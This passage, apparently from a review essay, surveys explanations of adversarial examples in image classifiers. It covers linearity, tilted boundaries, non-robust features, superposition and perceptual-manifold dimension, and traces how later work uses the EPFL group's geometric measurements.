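Some recent proofs assume that the network's weights are random rather than making assumptions about the images. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, uses the fact that rotation doesn't change the distribution of the random first-layer weights. Rotating the input therefore has the same effect as drawing new weights. If the activation functions are also symmetric, so that negating the input negates the output, the output is positive for exactly half of all rotated inputs and negative for the other half. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations then implies that almost any input is close to one whose output has the opposite sign.

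For a fully connected network with an ImageNet-sized input, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that some perturbation of at most 2.8% of the image's norm changes the output's sign. For convolutional networks, the guarantee depends on the number of channels at each position. A colour photograph has only three, so the guarantee is weak for a network that takes one directly as input. The theorem also applies to untrained networks, and training may move the boundary closer to the image or farther from it.

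Another line of work separates mistakes from justified changes of label. The 2018 limits for generated images and for the cube cover both, since a nearby image that gets a different label may truly belong to another class, while the limit for spheres covers only mistakes. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) considers only attacks that leave the true label unchanged. If the true classes have a flat boundary, a linear classifier's vulnerability to such attacks depends on the part of its weight vector that is perpendicular to the true one. A linear classifier that has learned the right direction is not vulnerable to them, even if many images lie close to its boundary.

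## Other explanations of adversarial vulnerability, and the influence of the geometric one

A perturbation computed for one network often fools other networks trained separately. The EPFL group attributed this transfer to decision boundaries that bend in similar directions, but did not explain why separately trained networks would have such boundaries. Transfer is therefore a good test of the other explanations of adversarial vulnerability.

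### Linearity

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. If an attacker shifts each of the n pixel values by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight in a linear classifier, the score rises by

εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. The L-infinity norm of the perturbation stays at ε, while its effect grows with the number of pixel values. If m is 0.01 and the shift is one brightness level (1/255), the score rises by 0.03 for an MNIST digit and by 5.9 for a standard ImageNet input.

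The fast gradient sign method follows from this argument, and its success was their main evidence. On MNIST, it made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They compared this with a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a learned reference point. The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of its altered digits, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was 1.2%.

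They explained transfer by proposing that all networks trained for the same task resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data. The weights of that classifier hardly depend on which sample of the data it learns from, so perturbations aligned with them should fool many networks. To test this, they gave digits that had fooled a deep network to a linear classifier and an RBF network. When the linear classifier was also wrong, it chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network. They concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant part of transfer, but not all of it.

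MNIST's handwritten digits are easy for a linear classifier, so deep networks may resemble one more closely on MNIST than on other datasets. According to *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Liu and colleagues found in 2017 that the linearity explanation does not hold for ImageNet networks.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a more direct test. Many networks are piecewise linear, so one can count how many linear pieces a straight path through the input space crosses. The image and its fast gradient sign version lay in different pieces, and paths in the adversarial direction crossed more pieces than paths in random directions. The paper presents these results as a refutation of the linear explanation. They refute the strict version, in which both images lie in the same piece, but a network's output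 can still change at a nearly constant rate along a path that crosses many pieces.

In both the linearity explanation and the EPFL account, a nearly flat boundary makes random noise far less effective than the worst perturbation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy expected more nonlinear networks to resist attacks better, whereas the EPFL group proposed lowering the curvature of the loss. The experiments with curvature penalties and local linearity favour the EPFL proposal.

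### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score also grows with the number of pixels, so the perturbation's relative effect need not change. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took a perturbation with an L2 length of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Both correspond to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel.

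They also constructed a task in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half. To reach its boundary, an attacker must turn the right half grey, which a person would notice.

Their own explanation starts from the observation that images occupy only a thin part of the input space. The boundary must separate the classes within that part, but it can extend beyond it at almost any angle. Suppose an image has two pixel values. The first is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the second is always 0. The boundary x = 0 classifies every image correctly and is at distance 1 from each. The tilted boundary x + 10y = 0 is just as accurate but only about 0.1 away, and the shortest perturbation that reaches it changes almost only the second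 value, which carries no information about the class.

If the second value varies slightly, tilting the boundary changes a few labels. In one of Tanay and Griffin's examples, the variance in the direction of the tilt is a million times smaller than in the direction that separates the classes. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees relabels only 0.2% of the images but moves the boundary about six times closer to the class averages.

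To see whether training produces such tilts, Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines on the 3s and 7s with seven levels of regularisation, which limits how closely a classifier fits its training images. The tilt, measured relative to a classifier that picks the class with the nearer average image, grew from about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation to 83 degrees with the weakest. As regularisation weakened, the perturbations changed from visible smears, shaped like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, to faint noise like the kind that fools deep networks. At the weakest levels, the training error approached zero while the test error rose. They therefore suggested that adversarial examples for deep networks are also a symptom of overfitting.

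One of their own results is hard to reconcile with this, because it shows that a severe tilt can occur without any loss of accuracy. When they first rescaled the data so that every direction had the same variance, the classifier became slightly more accurate on test images, but its tilt was about 90 degrees, and perturbations of length 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to change its labels.

Tilting predicts that the normal vector should lie largely in directions along which images vary little, which distance and curvature alone do not predict. The EPFL group's measurements on LeNet fit this prediction, because the shared curved directions contained much of the adversarial perturbations but very little of the differences between images. The two accounts therefore complement each other.

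Tanay and Griffin did not use overfitting to explain transfer, and transfer is a problem for that part of their explanation. If each boundary tilted to fit accidents of its training images, the boundaries of networks trained on different images should tilt in different directions, and perturbations should transfer poorly between them. The idea of tilting does not depend on overfitting, however. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along directions of low variance, which would explain why perturbations for adversarially trained networks stay closer to the surface on which natural images lie.

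### Useful features that people do not notice

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that the sensitive directions contain real information about the classes. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive when an attacker applies the worst small perturbation to each image, and non-robust otherwise. In the EPFL group's toy images, the direction of the line is a robust feature, while the faint tint is useful but non-robust.

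Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour features that people can see. To test whether the features behind adversarial perturbations are useful, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled.

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Add a small adversarial perturbation that makes an ordinary network label the image a cat.
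3. Store the altered image, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

In one version, they chose the new class at random. In the other, they always gave each class the label of the next class in the list, so a network that relied on visible content would give wrong answers on the test. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images. The version of ImageNet used here groups some of the original classes into nine broad ones.

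| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class fixed for each old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real images of the new class. In the random version, the perturbations might slightly strengthen visible features, and Goh found that a network can gain a little accuracy this way. The fixed version is stronger evidence, because its visible features point to the wrong answer.

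In a second experiment, they generated images that keep only the features an adversarially trained network uses. A network trained normally on these images had 85.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 48.2% under adversarial perturbations with an L2 length of up to 0.25. A network trained on the original images had only 4.5% accuracy under the same attack. The training images therefore affect robustness even when the training method stays the same.

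On this account, perturbations transfer because networks trained on different images of the same classes learn the same useful patterns. A perturbation that imitates those patterns fools them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on mislabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations transferred most often to the designs that learned most from these images. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) had already found that the subspaces of adversarial directions overlap considerably between networks, and Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the shared directions correspond to non-robust features.

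Their theoretical model also shows how this idea relates to tilting. If pixel values are independent and normally distributed, with the same variances in both classes, the most accurate linear classifier weights each value by the difference between its class averages divided by its variance. Suppose one value averages ±1 in the two classes with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best classifier gives the second value 40 times the weight of the first. Using both values instead of only the first raises accuracy from 84% to 99%, but reduces the distance from the class averages to the boundary from 1 to 0.125. The boundary tilts towards the direction of low variance because that direction is informative, and any large sample of the data would produce the same tilt.

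The EPFL account describes where the boundary lies and how it bends, and the feature account explains why training put it there. The feature account also predicts that removing the sensitive directions will reduce accuracy, whereas geometry alone gives no reason to expect this. Jetley and colleagues had also found such a loss when they removed the curved directions.

Non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer between networks, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. These cases are still consistent with the claim that non-robust features explain why other adversarial examples transfer.

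Other researchers question what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many respond to small parts of visible features, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary classification. If they were as useful as natural features, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

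### Features that share dimensions

An explanation that gained ground in 2025 is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all perpendicular. Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents four classes as north, east, south and west. East and west are opposite, so the network can read only the difference between the evidence for them. If an image contains evidence of 1 for east and 0.8 for north, the network correctly answers "east". An attacker who adds evidence of 0.3 for west lowers the score for east to 0.7, and the network answers "north", although the image still contains the most evidence for east.

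Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The networks use more superposition when features occur rarely, because rare features seldom interfere with each other. As Gorton and Lewis made the features rarer, superposition increased and the networks generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

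They also used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a small number of active features, to examine ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately, which suggests that these networks have less superposition. Projected gradient descent raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in these networks, so their evidence that it causes vulnerability comes from the small networks.

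Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which perturbations superposition makes effective. Their small networks use a matrix W to compress the input and then compute one score per class. The L2 perturbation that best moves an input from class j to class k points along

Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ),

where wⱼ and wₖ are the weight vectors that read out the two classes. The difference wₖ − wⱼ is the normal to the boundary inside the compressed layer, and multiplying by Wᵀ turns it into the normal in the input space. For a linear network, this is exactly the direction DeepFool finds. Superposition explains why this direction also contains components that belong to unrelated classes. In the experiments, perturbations from projected gradient descent had cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted direction. When the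 layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempted attacks all failed.

Stevinson and colleagues provide the most controlled evidence on transfer. They trained networks from different random starting weights and varied how the inputs were correlated. With independent inputs, the networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. With correlated pairs of inputs, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all classes in a ring, the networks arrived at almost the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Rotating one network's arrangement relative to another's does not affect transfer, because rotating the compressed layer does not change the best perturbation of the input.

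The effect is harder to see in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers and predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer but only 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. The two-dimensional layer also reduced accuracy to 59%, compared with 89% for ten dimensions. Strong weight decay produced a correlation of 0.79 without any narrow layer, because it led the network to use only about six dimensions.

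For every dataset, networks trained from different random starting weights arranged the classes similarly, with correlations of at least 0.80. This supports the explanation of transfer, although these networks shared a design and a training set. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and they present it as complementing the analysis of decision boundaries.

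### Misalignment between machine and human perception

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, start from the size of the regions. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs to which it assigns the class with a probability above 90%. To sample this set, they begin with random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then measure how many directions the samples spread over, using the participation ratio

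(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λ are the variances along the principal directions. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for natural images of one class. Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, the network confidently classifies far more inputs as cats than a person would. A region that extends in almost every direction also passes close to almost every image, which would explain why small perturbations are enough to fool the network.

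If this explanation is right, robust networks should have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues confirmed this on 18 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The ratio fell to about 250 for the most robust networks, still far above that of natural images. Most samples looked like noise, but for a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples from the classes with the lowest ratios were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer.

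The measured dimension partly depends on the distance to the boundary. Uniform random noise has a participation ratio of 3,072. If a tiny change to the noise makes a network confident, the resulting samples are still almost pure noise, so their ratio must also be close to 3,072. A high ratio therefore partly follows from the EPFL group's 2017 finding that class regions lie close to random images as well as natural ones. The comparison with human perception is new, as is the evidence that samples become recognisable when the ratio falls.

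High dimension alone does not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because two networks could each have a "cat" region close to every photograph of a dog, but in different directions. Non-robust features and superposition both provide a reason for the directions to agree.

### Transfer between robust networks

Adversarial training is a further test of the explanations because it changes how well perturbations transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) applied the same adversarial training to 36 convolutional and transformer network designs. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained networks transferred significantly better than those computed on ordinary ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared the parts of the input to which pairs of networks were sensitive. The similarity was close to zero if either network was ordinary,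 but consistently positive if both were robust, and transfer followed the same pattern. Between robust networks, plain projected gradient descent was about as effective as an attack designed to transfer.

These results complicate the account of Ilyas and colleagues. Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features, so if these were the only source of transfer, perturbations computed on robust networks should transfer less. One possible explanation is that robust networks have fewer features to choose from and so share more of them. Another explanation is geometric. Adversarial training flattens the boundary, so a direction computed at one point stays effective over a longer distance and may depend less on the details of one network. Neither study distinguishes between these explanations.

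### Which of the group's ideas others use

Most researchers who propose newer explanations cite the EPFL papers without building on them. Ilyas and colleagues discuss several of the papers. They object that the 2016 noise paper links adversarial robustness to noise robustness without explaining noise robustness. They reinterpret universal perturbations as non-robust features. They respond to the 2018 limit on any classifier's robustness by saying that researchers can train reasonably robust networks in practice. Gorton and Lewis mention DeepFool and universal perturbations only in a list of attacks, and they credit geometric explanations to other researchers. Salvatore and colleagues name the leading explanations and credit the one about decision boundaries to Tanay and Griffin. Stevinson and colleagues come closest to using the EPFL group's account. They credit the group with showing that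 decision boundaries bend little near the data, and offer superposition as the reason for the boundaries' orientation.

Several of the group's claims are now mainly of historical interest. None of these newer explanations uses the 2015 claim that classifiers are too inflexible, the group's theorems on random noise, or its curvature theorem for universal perturbations. Most later universal attacks don't measure curvature either.

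The quantities the group measured have lasted better than its explanations. Researchers still compute the distance to the boundary, usually with stronger tools than DeepFool, and some train networks to control it. Two of the 18 networks that Salvatore and colleagues tested come from such methods. Ding and colleagues (2020) train networks to increase the distance directly. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) argue that adversarial training can make the distance too large, and they reduce it to regain accuracy.

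Adversarial subspaces are also a working concept, but the EPFL group shares the credit for them. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* introduced a way to estimate how many perpendicular directions fool a network. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance ρ, a perturbation of length ε crosses it only if its direction has a component of at least ρ/ε along the normal. The squared components of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so there can be at most

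(ε/ρ)²

such directions. A perturbation five times the minimal length can therefore point in up to 25 perpendicular directions. This is the EPFL group's square-root law for random subspaces in another form. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the method found many such directions, and a large percentage of them transferred between networks.

*PubDef* (2023) uses the idea to design a defence against attacks computed on public models. If those attacks lie in a small subspace, training on a few of them should protect against the rest. An analysis of 264 perturbations for each of three CIFAR-10 images found some evidence of such a subspace when the source networks had been trained to be robust. The paper credits the concept to Tramèr and colleagues, not to the EPFL group. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) studies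 how an attack's success depends on the subspace available to it, much as the EPFL group had done with semi-random noise.

Researchers still use curvature in training methods that make the loss more linear. Paiton and colleagues also measured it, keeping the EPFL group's sign convention. Besides distance and curvature, they recorded which classes lie near an image, and found that a typical image had more classes nearby after adversarial training.

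Members of the group also connected their geometry with the debate about features. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, including Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, measured the distance to the boundary in different subspaces. They found that networks are highly insensitive to directions that do not help to distinguish the classes, so the boundary is close only in directions that do. In this geometric version of the feature account, the distance to the boundary in a given direction indicates whether the network uses that feature.
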